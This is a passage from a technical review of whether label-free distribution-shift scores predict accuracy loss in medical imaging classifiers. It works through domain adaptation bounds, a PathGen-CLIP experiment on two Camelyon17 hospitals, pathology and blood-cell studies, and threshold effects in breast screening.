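A more direct approach is to train on matched images. *Contrastive fine-tuning* adjusted seven foundation models so that the same tissue gets similar embeddings under different scanners and stains. The test was to find a tile's counterpart among 256 candidates, using scanners or stains that were not in the fine-tuning data. Success rates rose from 75–98% to at least 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The stain results may be lower partly because changing the stain required a neighbouring slice of tissue, which does not contain exactly the same cells.

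*The Matching Principle* (2026) puts the idea in general terms, for shifts that change the input but not the label, such as a stain change that should not alter a pathologist's diagnosis. Its training method penalises the network's sensitivity in the directions that images are expected to shift in deployment. The protection depends on choosing those directions well.

This insensitivity has limits. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, then tested it on angles from −25 to 125 degrees. Accuracy was nearly the same at every angle from −5 to 85 degrees, including angles not used in training, but not outside that range. They call the set of inputs on which a model still works its generalization region, and consider it impossible in practice to map exactly. Images from a scanner similar to those in the training set may fall inside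 the region, while images from a more unusual scanner may fall outside it.

### What the theory of domain adaptation guarantees

There is a well-known theorem that connects shift scores with errors, and it is easy to read too much into it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when a classifier fitted to one set of data meets another. Apart from a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, their result is

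error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

Both d and λ depend on a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given embedding. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. The joint-error term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new images that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

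To prove the bound, let h be the hospital's classifier and h* the one that achieves λ. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the new data at most ½d more often than on the old. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the new data is therefore at most its error on the old data, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the old and new data.

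Because d needs no labels and has no sign, it is an input shift score, and the proxy A-distance is a common stand-in for it. The theorem may therefore seem to justify treating a high score as a warning. But an upper bound only limits how bad things can get. For the family of linear classifiers, the four-case example gives these values:

- In (a), the bound is 0.159 + 0.988 + 0.317 = 1.464, and the actual error is 0.159.
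- In (c), the bound is 0.159 + 0.149 + 0.467 = 0.775, and the actual error is 0.309.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound for (a) does not limit the error. It is nearly twice the bound for (c), although the actual error in (a) is about half that in (c). This happens because d comes from the pair of classifiers most affected by the shift, which may be unrelated to the hospital's classifier. In (a), the hospital's classifier is h*, so the two disagree on no images.

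The guarantee in *The Matching Principle* also works in only one direction. It assumes that the final step's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the embedding moves. A small movement therefore guarantees a small change in the output, but the output may change little even when the embedding moves far. Keeping the movement small makes sense as a target for training a foundation model, which has to serve many possible classifiers. A hospital that runs one classifier needs to know only how embeddings move across that classifier's boundary.

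A low score does not guarantee that the model will stay accurate either, because λ may be large. In (c), the divergence contributes only 0.149, while λ contributes 0.467. Calculating λ requires correct answers for the new images, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable". Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in the applications they have in mind, because if no classifier works on both sets of data, there is little hope of transferring one.

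### When the diagnosis changes and the images do not

In (b) and (c), the relationship between the embedding and the disease changes along with the images. An image with x₁ = 1 has an 88% probability of disease at first, but only 73% in (c). A shift score can detect these shifts because the embeddings also move, but it can't detect a pure concept shift, in which the distribution of embeddings stays the same.

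Suppose a new guideline extends the definition of disease to borderline cases, so that every image with x₁ between −1 and 0 counts as diseased. About 17% of all images change from correct "normal" results to missed cases. Accuracy drops from 0.841 to 0.671, a larger loss than in any of the four earlier cases, while all the input shift scores stay at zero.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a version of their theorem that covers this case by replacing λ with the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. Here the old error is 0.159, the divergence is zero and the labelling difference is 0.171, which gives an upper bound of 0.329 after rounding. The actual error is also 0.329, so it equals the upper bound.

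*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed how the labels arose in tabular data and left the inputs alone. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, fell substantially. KS tests on the three most influential features never gave a p-value below 0.05, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions, stayed far below its alarm threshold. Roughly this result was guaranteed, since the inputs did not change. It confirms that input tests can miss a loss of performance, but it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

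Jahanifar and colleagues consider this kind of shift common in pathology and too rarely addressed. Pathologists can disagree about which cells are dividing or which Gleason grade to give a prostate cancer, so identical images can get different labels when different pathologists read them. Changes in treatment have a similar effect on models that predict survival, because patients whose slides look the same may live longer once a better drug is available.

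More elaborate label-free methods have the same problem. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* monitors disagreement between models instead of distance between images, but its proof that disagreement reveals a loss of accuracy assumes that the labelling rule has not changed. A hospital will usually know when an official guideline changes and can recheck its models then, but it gets no notice when its own pathologists gradually change how they grade borderline cases.

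## What happened when one pathology model met two new scanners?

Guan and Zhou ran an experiment that closely resembles the laboratory's problem. They computed input shift scores for images from two hospitals with different scanners, then used the correct labels, which a working laboratory would not have, to check whether a frozen tumour classifier performed worse on those images. Compared with the reference set, the classifier did much worse at one hospital and slightly better at the other, where one of the shift scores was twice as high.

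### The model and the images

The classifier, PathGen-CLIP, is a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with descriptions from 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. To classify tumours with it, Guan and Zhou gave it two short sentences, one describing an image of tumour stained with H&E (the routine pink and purple stain) and the other describing an image of normal tissue with the same stain. The model compares each image with both sentences.

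One part of the network turns the image into an embedding z of 512 numbers, and another part turns the two sentences into embeddings t₁ (tumour) and t₀ (normal). With all three scaled to length 1, the probability of tumour works out as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α z·(t₁ − t₀)))

where α is a fixed constant and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The answer is "tumour" when p is above 0.5, which happens when the image's embedding is closer to the tumour sentence than to the normal one. This is a linear final step with t₁ − t₀ as its weights.

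The images come from Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Guan and Zhou used the version that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared for *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks for testing models on data unlike their training data. In this version, ten annotated slides per hospital are cut into 96-by-96-pixel patches, and a patch is labelled as tumour if its central 32-by-32-pixel square contains any tumour. Half the patches from each new site show tumour, as do half of those in the reference set, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the results.

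The reference set consists of 33,560 patches from sites 1 to 3, which share a scanner. Site 4 contributes 34,904 patches from a Hamamatsu scanner, and site 5 contributes 85,054 from a Philips scanner. PathGen-CLIP was not trained on Camelyon17.

The sites differ in staining and patients as well as scanners, so the experiment tests a change of hospital, not just a change of scanner. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) wanted the original collection, described in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, to capture differences in both staining and scanning. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation between these hospitals.

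It is also not entirely certain which scanner belongs to which site number. *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) confirms that three of the hospitals share a scanner and that the other two each use a different one. But Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence Field for Histopathology* that the released site numbers have no authenticated link to hospital names. If Guan and Zhou mistakenly swapped the Hamamatsu and Philips labels, the comparison of scores with accuracy would not change.

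### The scores and the outcome

Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new site and scored every batch against the full reference set using MMD, the Wasserstein distance, the Mahalanobis distance and the AUC of a simple domain classifier. The scores below are multiples of their baseline, the average score of 20 batches of the same size drawn from the reference set.

| Measure | Site 4 | Site 5 |
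|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 25 | about 25 |
| Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| Domain classifier's AUC | about 2 | about 2 |
| Change in PathGen-CLIP's own AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Every score would have set off an alarm at both sites. For a hospital that judges its model by AUC, only the alarm at site 4 would have been right.

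The loss at site 4 was serious. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of up to 0.06 at site 5 means the AUC on the reference set was at most about 0.94. The AUC at site 4 was therefore roughly 0.7 or lower.

Three of the four scores did not distinguish between the two sites. This was unavoidable for the domain classifier, since its multiple cannot exceed about 2. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated the sites, but it ranked them in the wrong order.

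### What the predicted probabilities looked like

To see why the outcomes differed, Guan and Zhou plotted the model's tumour probabilities for each site's patches, with one histogram for true tumour patches and another for normal ones. On the reference set, the normal patches clustered near 0 and the tumour patches near 1. At site 5, the two histograms were still well separated despite the very large shift scores. At site 4, both moved towards 0.5 and overlapped heavily, and the model often gave near-even probabilities, such as 47% tumour and 53% normal.

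The overlap lowered the AUC. If all the probabilities had moved towards 0.5 but kept their order, the AUC would have stayed the same. A constant offset can't explain the loss either, because it doesn't change a linear classifier's ranking. So tumour and normal patches at site 4 must have become harder to distinguish in the one direction the classifier uses. Guan and Zhou do not establish what in the stain, scanner or tissue caused this.

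A hospital would not have the labels needed to sort the patches into tumour and normal, so it could draw only the combined histogram, not these two. Guan and Zhou then build a confidence index that needs no labels, based on how close the probabilities are to 0.5.

### How much two hospitals can prove

The 20 batches per site make the result look better supported than it is. At site 4, 20 batches of 5,000 make 100,000 draws from 34,904 patches, so the average patch appears in nearly three batches. Even without this overlap, batches from one site would agree closely even if the result were peculiar to that site, because an AUC near 0.7 computed from 5,000 balanced patches has a standard error of only about 0.007. The AUC fell by 0.23 to 0.25 in all 20 batches, but this is evidence about only one set of slides.

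Siddique and colleagues give an idea of how uncertain these results are. They trained their own classifiers on patches from sites 1 to 3, tested them at the other two, and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole patients instead of single patches. One network had an AUC of 0.735 at site 4, with a 95% interval from 0.393 (worse than guessing) to 0.869 (fairly good). That interval comes from the same 34,904 patches, but the site has only eight patients to resample. Litjens and colleagues explain that even these are artificial, because the organisers created them by grouping slides. Another ten slides from the same hospital might have given PathGen-CLIP a much smaller loss, or a larger one.

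The multiples also need care, because the baseline batches come from the same set they are compared with, so the baseline measures only random sampling variation. Two hospitals with the same scanner and no problems would probably differ by more than that. The reference set pools three such hospitals, so Guan and Zhou could have better estimated an ordinary difference between hospitals by scoring one of them against the other two.

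The multiples also depend on the batch size. If the Mahalanobis score compares a batch's average with the reference average, the multiples would have been about 41 and 85 with batches of 500, instead of 130 and 270. Batch size affects the comparison between the sites less, because both scores are divided by the same baseline.

Despite these weaknesses, site 5 refutes the idea that a large shift implies harm, because one counterexample is enough. The model did well on the same patches that received high shift scores, so the counterexample holds whether or not other slides from that hospital would behave the same way.

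The experiment gives almost no information about how often a large shift is harmless, because it covers only two shifts, one of which did harm. Even if the two sites had been a random sample of all possible changes of hospital, the 95% interval for the share that do harm would run from about 1% to 99%.

The two sites are not a random sample, because Koh and colleagues built WILDS from datasets in which a shift had caused a large drop in performance. They left out several others, such as product reviews from different years, partly because the drops were modest. They also chose site 5 as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, which agrees with its higher Mahalanobis score. A benign result there is therefore more surprising than it would be in an ordinary sample, but two sites chosen this way are still no better for estimating how often such results occur.

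### Other models on the same images

Koh and colleagues had tested a different model on the same three sets of patches. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch on 302,436 other patches from sites 1 to 3, and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. Average accuracy was 93.2% on the 33,560 patches that Guan and Zhou later used as their reference set, 84.9% on the patches from site 4, and 70.3% on those from site 5.

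The WILDS network's performance fell by 23 percentage points at site 5, where PathGen-CLIP was unharmed, and by 8 at site 4, where PathGen-CLIP failed. If a hospital had run the WILDS network and monitored it with shift scores from PathGen-CLIP's embeddings, the Mahalanobis multiples would still have been 130 for site 4 and 270 for site 5, but they would have correctly ranked site 5 as worse. Whether a shift is harmful depends on both the model and the shift, so a score computed from the images alone can't rank the sites correctly for both models.

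This comparison is uncertain for two reasons. First, the 33,560 patches come from the same 30 slides as the network's training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap, so the 93.2% may overstate the network's initial performance and exaggerate its later losses. Second, Koh and colleagues report accuracy, while Guan and Zhou report AUC. A network can lose accuracy but keep its AUC if its probabilities all drift to one side of the threshold.

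Siddique and colleagues address both problems by reporting AUCs and keeping some patients from the three familiar hospitals out of training. They compared a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters; a vision transformer, which treats the image as a grid of small squares; and their own classifier, Evidence Field.

| Model | Measure | Sites 1–3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
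| PathGen-CLIP | Change in AUC | baseline | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| WILDS baseline network | Accuracy | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Convolutional network | AUC | 0.978 | 0.735 | 0.766 |
| Vision transformer | AUC | 0.945 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Evidence Field | AUC | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.945 |

The convolutional network's AUC fell by 0.21 at site 5, and at its usual threshold it missed more than half of the tumour patches there. The transformer's AUC fell by 0.15 and Evidence Field's by 0.03. The first two drops make it unlikely that thresholds or familiar slides alone explain the WILDS result.

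Evidence Field reached an AUC of 0.936 on the site 4 patches. This counts against the possibility that PathGen-CLIP failed on them mainly because no classifier could pick out the tumour, rather than because of the shift.

These figures also have wide intervals, but the differences between models are more reliable because every model was tested on the same patients. Resampling whole patients gave a 95% interval of 0.108 to 0.432 for Evidence Field's lead over the convolutional network at site 5. The comparison was not quite even, because Siddique and colleagues tried four training recipes for their own classifier and only one for each of the others. However, all four recipes gave similar AUCs at both sites.

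Evidence Field may have stayed steady because it measures each pixel's colour partly against the average and spread of colour in the same image, which would largely cancel a uniform change in stain. Siddique and colleagues did not test the classifier without this step, so this explanation is a guess.

Changing how a model is trained can also change how much accuracy it loses under the same shift. Koh and colleagues moved one of site 5's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the test images and their distance from sites 1 to 3 had not changed. The random seed used in training mattered too. Across the ten copies of the WILDS network, accuracy at site 5 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the same shift hurt some copies far more than others. Part of that variation is unrelated to the shift, since the standard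 deviation was already 5.2 points on the familiar hospitals.

Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL, a training method that comes close to minimising a shift score directly. It penalises a network when the averages and covariances of its embeddings differ between the training hospitals. Compared with ordinary training, CORAL raised accuracy slightly at site 4, from 84.9% to 86.2%. At site 5, the unfamiliar hospital that looked most different, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 59.5%, a drop too large for random seeds alone to explain. This was a weak test of the idea, because CORAL had no images from site 5 and the tuning procedure selected the lightest penalty available.

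## Do larger shift scores go with larger performance losses in other studies?

Several pathology studies found that models lost more accuracy on data with higher shift scores, while other studies found almost no relationship. Much of the disagreement comes from whether a study varied the model, the kind of shift, or only the size of the shift.

### Mitosis detectors on unfamiliar scanners

Pathologists count dividing cells, called mitotic figures, to judge how fast a tumour is growing. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained a then-standard detector on images from one scanner and tested it on images from others. All the images show breast cancers from a single Dutch medical centre, with the same type of stain, so differences between hospitals can't explain the results. But each scanner's images came from a different 50 patients, so differences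 between patients could also have affected the results.

Aubreville measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It is high only if a detector finds most of the dividing cells and raises few false alarms. The detectors averaged 0.683 on the scanner they were trained on and 0.359 on a different one. (The abstract gives the second figure as 0.325, but the paper's table supports 0.359.)

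Aubreville trained a domain classifier on the features in each detector's last hidden layer and used half the usual proxy A-distance as the shift score, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The correlation between this score and F1 was 0.039. It would be close to −1 if high scores reliably went with poor detection.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1, own scanner | F1, other scanner | Loss | Shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
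| Hamamatsu XR | Aperio CS2 | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.440 | 0.861 |
| Hamamatsu XR | Hamamatsu S360 | 0.578 | 0.190 | 0.388 | 0.567 |
| Aperio CS2 | Hamamatsu XR | 0.751 | 0.390 | 0.361 | 0.946 |
| Aperio CS2 | Hamamatsu S360 | 0.751 | 0.433 | 0.318 | 0.931 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | Hamamatsu XR | 0.721 | 0.432 | 0.289 | 0.769 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | Aperio CS2 | 0.721 | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.741 |

The lowest shift score goes with the second-largest loss. The loss also depends on the direction of transfer. It was 0.318 from the CS2 to the S360 but only 0.147 in the other direction. A Wasserstein distance in a shared embedding would be the same in both directions. Aubreville's score can differ by direction because it uses each detector's own features, but it was higher for the direction with the larger loss in only one of the three scanner pairs.

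Performance fell seriously in all six transfers in the table, so an alarm would have been right every time. The score did not correctly rank the losses by severity, which is a harder task. This may be partly because domain-classifier scores level off, and four of the six are above 0.75. The data also can't rule out a moderate relationship between score and loss, because there are only six averages, each from a test set of ten images per scanner.

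### Blood cells and 15 newer models

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested 15 frozen encoders, which are networks that turn images into embeddings. A linear classifier trained on each encoder's embeddings sorted white blood cells into five types. The training images came from one public dataset and the test images from three others, with different microscopes, laboratories and preparation methods. The performance measure was macro-F1, the average of the five cell types' F1 scores, which weights rare and common types equally.

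All 15 encoders scored at least 0.98 on held-out images from the training dataset. On the other datasets, macro-F1 fell by 34–72% according to the paper's summary and by 29–75% in the individual results.

In tests of 11 of the encoders, a classifier identified which of the four datasets an image came from using its embedding, with 99.7% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 25%. Differences in the mix of cell types between datasets can't explain this, because Sharma and Tapadiva equalised the mix, and accuracy was still 99.0% within a single cell type. Accuracy was lower for recognising the cell type, at 89.1%.

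How accurately the encoders identified the dataset had almost no relationship with the loss of performance (rank correlation ρ of about −0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1). This comparison could hardly have been informative, since the accuracies all lay between 99.0% and 100%.

Sharma and Tapadiva measured how far the average of each feature moved, and encoders with smaller shifts tended to have higher macro-F1. The correlation was 0.30 on MLL23, which they call the most shifted dataset, and averaged 0.59 on the others. With 15 encoders, a correlation of 0.30 could easily be chance. The classifiers' average confidence tracked macro-F1 less closely, with a correlation of 0.04 on MLL23 and an average of −0.16 on the others. Choosing the encoder with the smallest shift gave a macro-F1 0.236 below that of the best encoder, no better than choosing by accuracy on the original data (0.235 below).

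These correlations compare different encoders on the same new data. A hospital usually has one model and wants to compare different batches. Averaging the published results over the 15 encoders gives a rough idea of how that comparison turns out:

| New dataset | Sharma and Tapadiva's ranking of the shift | Average macro-F1 | Range across encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matek | smallest | 0.52 | 0.36–0.65 |
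| Raabin | middle | 0.35 | 0.25–0.45 |
| MLL23 | largest | 0.55 | 0.39–0.70 |

The encoders did best, on average, on the dataset with the largest shift. They did worst on Raabin, whose images come from a smartphone attached to a microscope. A hospital that used the size of the shift to judge severity would have worried most about the dataset where the encoders did best. However, three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and some may be harder than others for any classifier.

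The encoders also failed in different ways. On MLL23, the classifier built on DinoBloom-B, an encoder made for blood cells, recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and misclassified most of the rest as neutrophils, while the one built on the general-purpose encoder DINOv2-B recognised 82%. DinoBloom was trained partly on MLL23, so including a scanner's images in an encoder's training data did not guarantee good results on them.

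Some of the performance loss came from a shift across the classifiers' decision boundaries. When Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions in which the datasets' average embeddings differed most and retrained the classifiers, average macro-F1 rose by 0.063 on the new datasets and did not fall on the original one. The total loss was around 0.5, so most of it had other causes.

Calibration also got much worse. The expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.004 on the original dataset to 0.35 on the new ones, where the classifiers were often confident in wrong answers. A standard correction fitted to the original data reduced the error only to about 0.31, but fitting it to 32 labelled images from the new dataset reduced it to 0.09. Calibration was worst on Raabin for 13 of the 15 encoders, and again this was not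 the dataset with the largest shift.

One label-free signal measures how evenly a classifier's predictions are spread across the cell types. Selecting encoders by this signal identified the best one when all five types were equally common. Real blood contains far more neutrophils than basophils, and with realistic proportions the selected encoders scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best. A good classifier should give uneven predictions when some cell types are more common than others.

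### Chest X-rays during the arrival of COVID-19

A hospital's data can also shift without a change of equipment. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) covers 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. COVID-19 brought a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, and patients with other diseases came in less often. A classifier predicted which of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, each X-ray showed.

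Kore and colleagues used an MMD test to compare samples of 500 images from different 30-day periods. They represented each image by an embedding from a separate network and the classifier's 14 outputs. The test detected the start of the first wave and later its end, with some delay. The classifier's average AUC over the 14 findings stayed about the same throughout.

By average AUC, then, this large shift was benign. Kore and colleagues, however, conclude from it that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, and they recommend monitoring the inputs as well.

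They have good reasons. When labels are slow or expensive to get, a hospital can use a drift alarm to decide when to pay for a new check. Even when a hospital checks performance regularly, drift can make its labelled sample out of date. To adapt their example, suppose 8% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. A labelled sample of 90 men and 10 women would give an overall figure of about 9%. If the hospital's patients later became 90% women, the true figure would be about 19%, but a sample with the old proportions would still give 9%. Drift can also disrupt programs that extract labels from radiologists' reports, which is how this study got its own labels. In all these uses, the alarm only needs to prompt someone to check the model or its labels, not predict what they will find.

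The stable AUC is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The 14 findings did not include COVID-19, so the AUC did not measure how well the classifier handled it. Averaging can also hide losses. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for individual findings changed more.

Whether the test detected a change depended heavily on the number of images. In one simulation, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the new sample with X-rays of men only. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the sample. With 4,000 images, replacing 40% brought it below 0.05. Collecting 4,000 X-rays may take a large radiology department days and a small one months.

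The test's sensitivity also depended on the kind of patient. With samples of 4,000, it detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected patients over 65 only when there were an extra 30% of them. AUC was fairly stable in most of these simulations, so the differences in sensitivity had little to do with how much the classifier's performance fell.

### Scanner changes often do lower performance

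However, scanner changes usually lowered performance in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024). Guo, Lu and colleagues trained networks on images from one group of scanners, usually a single manufacturer's, and tested them on images from another. They did this in both directions on seven public datasets, and AUC fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-rays and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that AUC fell least for CT because its settings are more standardised.

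Many of the losses were small. If a hospital tolerated a loss of 0.05, only four of the 14 changes would count as harmful. The MRI average depends heavily on one prostate comparison, in which AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about the same as guessing. Without that comparison, the average would be −0.034.

Performance loss also depended on the direction of transfer here. On chest X-rays, a network trained on one manufacturer's images lost 0.116 on the other's, while the loss in the reverse direction was 0.018. On prostate MRI, the losses in the two directions were 0.286 and 0.035. The paper's table lists the larger MRI loss for the network trained on Siemens images, but its appendix describes that network as the one that transferred well, so it is unclear which direction had the larger loss.

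Guo and colleagues did not compute shift scores, so their study can't show whether a score would have predicted the losses. But a symmetric score in a fixed embedding would have been the same for both chest X-ray transfers, even though one loss was six times the other. Differences between the patients imaged on the two sets of scanners may explain some of that gap.

The task can affect performance as much as the scanner does. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested ten pathology foundation models on images from unfamiliar hospitals and scanners. Performance stayed high when the models had to decide whether a whole slide contained tumour, but fell clearly when they had to assign small patches to several tissue types. The two tasks used different collections of slides, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

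### Scores that do track accuracy

The best evidence in favour of shift scores comes from scores that use the monitored model's own features. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, proposed one called representation shift. An image network contains many filters, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. For every filter in the last convolutional layer, they recorded its average response to each old image and each new one. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the old and new responses, and averaged over all L filters:

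R = (1/L) × (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L)

If a network has learned to ignore colour, R should stay low after a change of colour, however different the images look.

They trained small tumour classifiers on images from one of the three scanners in Camelyon17 and tested them on the other two. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.7 percentage points with ordinary training, but by only 4.75 points with stain augmentation. Representation shift was also much smaller with stain augmentation, and across all the results, higher shift went with lower accuracy. They note that the relationship is not one-to-one, because accuracy also depends on the network's final layers. In a 2020 journal article, Stacke, Eilertsen and Unger extended the work to many more types of shift. They again found that representation shift correlated highly with performance loss, and report that it did better than existing measures.

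In the 2019 experiment, at least, part of the correlation probably comes from comparing differently trained networks, because stain augmentation both lowers R and protects accuracy. The correlation is useful to someone choosing between networks, but it is weaker evidence that a hospital can use R to predict which new batch will reduce the accuracy of the one network it already uses.

In *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (2022), Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues applied the same measure to a network that outlines glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. The network was trained on slides with one stain. They used another network to recolour slides with four other stains to look like the original. The recolouring left artefacts that people can't see.

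| Original stain of the recoloured slides | Representation shift | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones H&E | 0.097 | 0.849 |
| Sirius Red | 0.119 | 0.870 |
| CD34 | 0.138 | 0.754 |
| CD68 | 0.248 | 0.683 |

The correlation across these four averages is about −0.90. It was −0.73 for a score from a separate network that had learned only what the original images look like and wasn't trained on the task. Nisar and colleagues think the first score did better because it uses features that the outlining network had learned for its task. That makes sense, although the test was small, with four stains from ten patients.

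In *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology* (2023), Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each trained model, which is closer to a hospital's situation. They trained ten versions of a classifier to find breast cancer metastases in whole slides from the Camelyon collections, then tested them on 302 slides from a hospital in another country. They also looked at four overlapping subsets of those slides, divided by type of surgery and type of cancer.

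Fréchet Domain Distance compares the averages and covariances of two sets of features. It uses only the 64 patches in each slide that the classifier weights most heavily. Its average correlation with performance loss was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for representation shift. The average change in the classifier's confidence had a correlation of −0.29 with the loss, and this correlation varied widely between the ten versions.

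A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half the variation in the losses, and that figure may be too high. Each correlation uses the full set of new slides and its four subsets, which share many of the same slides. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also chose the number 64 because it gave the best correlation on these data.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' score still could not distinguish improvements in performance from losses, which they acknowledge may be a problem in practice and leave to future work. For example, the classifiers did better on slides with ductal carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer, than on the familiar test slides, with an AUC of 0.92 instead of 0.87.

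### Does the embedding follow the hospital or the disease?

PathoROB, a benchmark for pathology foundation models, compares how strongly a model's embeddings reflect the tissue with how strongly they reflect the hospital. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), using images of 28 types of tissue and disease from 34 medical centres. The version published in *Nature Communications* (2026) reported weaknesses in all 20 models tested.

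The benchmark's main measure, the robustness index, compares how often an image's nearest neighbours in embedding space share its biological class, such as tumour or normal, with how often they share its medical centre. An earlier study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), introduced the index using 50 neighbours per image. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, meaning that cancer type influenced its embeddings more than medical centre did.

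According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in PathoROB, a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. But Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon images were grouped mainly by hospital, while Virchow2's were grouped mainly by tumour and normal tissue, and only then by hospital. A domain classifier could therefore give both models a high shift score even though Virchow2 organises the images much more usefully.

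PathoROB also tested the models' outputs and found that embeddings dominated by hospital-specific features can cause serious diagnostic errors. In one case, a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. Using more robust models or correcting the embeddings afterwards reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

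The robustness index is not an input shift score, because calculating it requires labels for the tissue or disease in each image. A hospital can use it to help choose a foundation model, but not to monitor unlabelled images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out two further limits. The index is a single pooled number, so it can't identify a vulnerable group of images. It also silently leaves out images without suitable neighbours, so it may score different models on different images.

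### What could reconcile the results?

Using the model's own features probably helps, because it removes changes that don't affect those features, but it is not enough on its own. Aubreville also used the detectors' own features and found no relationship. On the two unfamiliar Camelyon17 hospitals, scores from the classifier's own embeddings did not identify the hospital where it performed worse. The formula may explain part of the difference in results, since representation shift keeps growing as the features move further apart, while Aubreville's score levels off.

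A score is also more likely to track losses when all the shifts are of one kind and differ mainly in size. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose a worsening scanner fault always moves the images at 30 degrees to the decision boundary. Shifts of 1, 2 and 3 units then reduce accuracy from 0.841 to 0.812, 0.739 and 0.651, so a larger score always means a larger loss. This relationship can disappear when the shifts are in different directions.

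Nisar and colleagues' experiment resembles the gradual fault. All four sets of slides went through the same kind of recolouring, and one network performed the same task on all of them. The three blood-cell datasets differ in microscope, staining and preparation, so there is little reason to expect their shifts to be in the same direction.

A hospital could therefore use a shift score to estimate performance loss if it had already measured how its own model's performance changes with that score under the kind of shift it expects. For a stain that slowly fades, it might label a few batches at different stages of fading and compare the model's performance on them. The relationship it found might not hold for a new scanner.

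## Can a shift that leaves the AUC unchanged still do harm?

A shift can do harm without changing the AUC, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, while a clinic acts on whether each case scores above a fixed threshold. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more patients cross the threshold. PathGen-CLIP at site 5 and the chest X-ray classifier during COVID-19 both kept their AUC, but a threshold chosen before the shift might no longer have worked well for them.

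### When every score rises by the same amount

Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 of them have cancer. A classifier's scores follow N(0,1) for the healthy women and N(2.5,1) for the women with cancer. The clinic recalls every woman who scores above 1.645 for further tests. Then a new scanner adds 0.5 to every score, as it would if it moved every embedding the same distance perpendicular to the decision boundary. The last row of the table shows a scanner that subtracts 0.5 instead.

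| Change in scores | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 80.4% | 95.0% | 8.0 | 49.5 | 94.9% |
| +0.5 | 0.961 | 91.2% | 87.4% | 9.1 | 124.9 | 87.4% |
| −0.5 | 0.961 | 63.9% | 98.4% | 6.4 | 15.8 | 98.1% |

After the rise, the clinic recalls 134 women instead of 57 or 58. Of the 76 or so extra recalls, 75 are false alarms and about one finds a cancer. After the fall, the clinic has 34 fewer false alarms but misses one or two more cancers.

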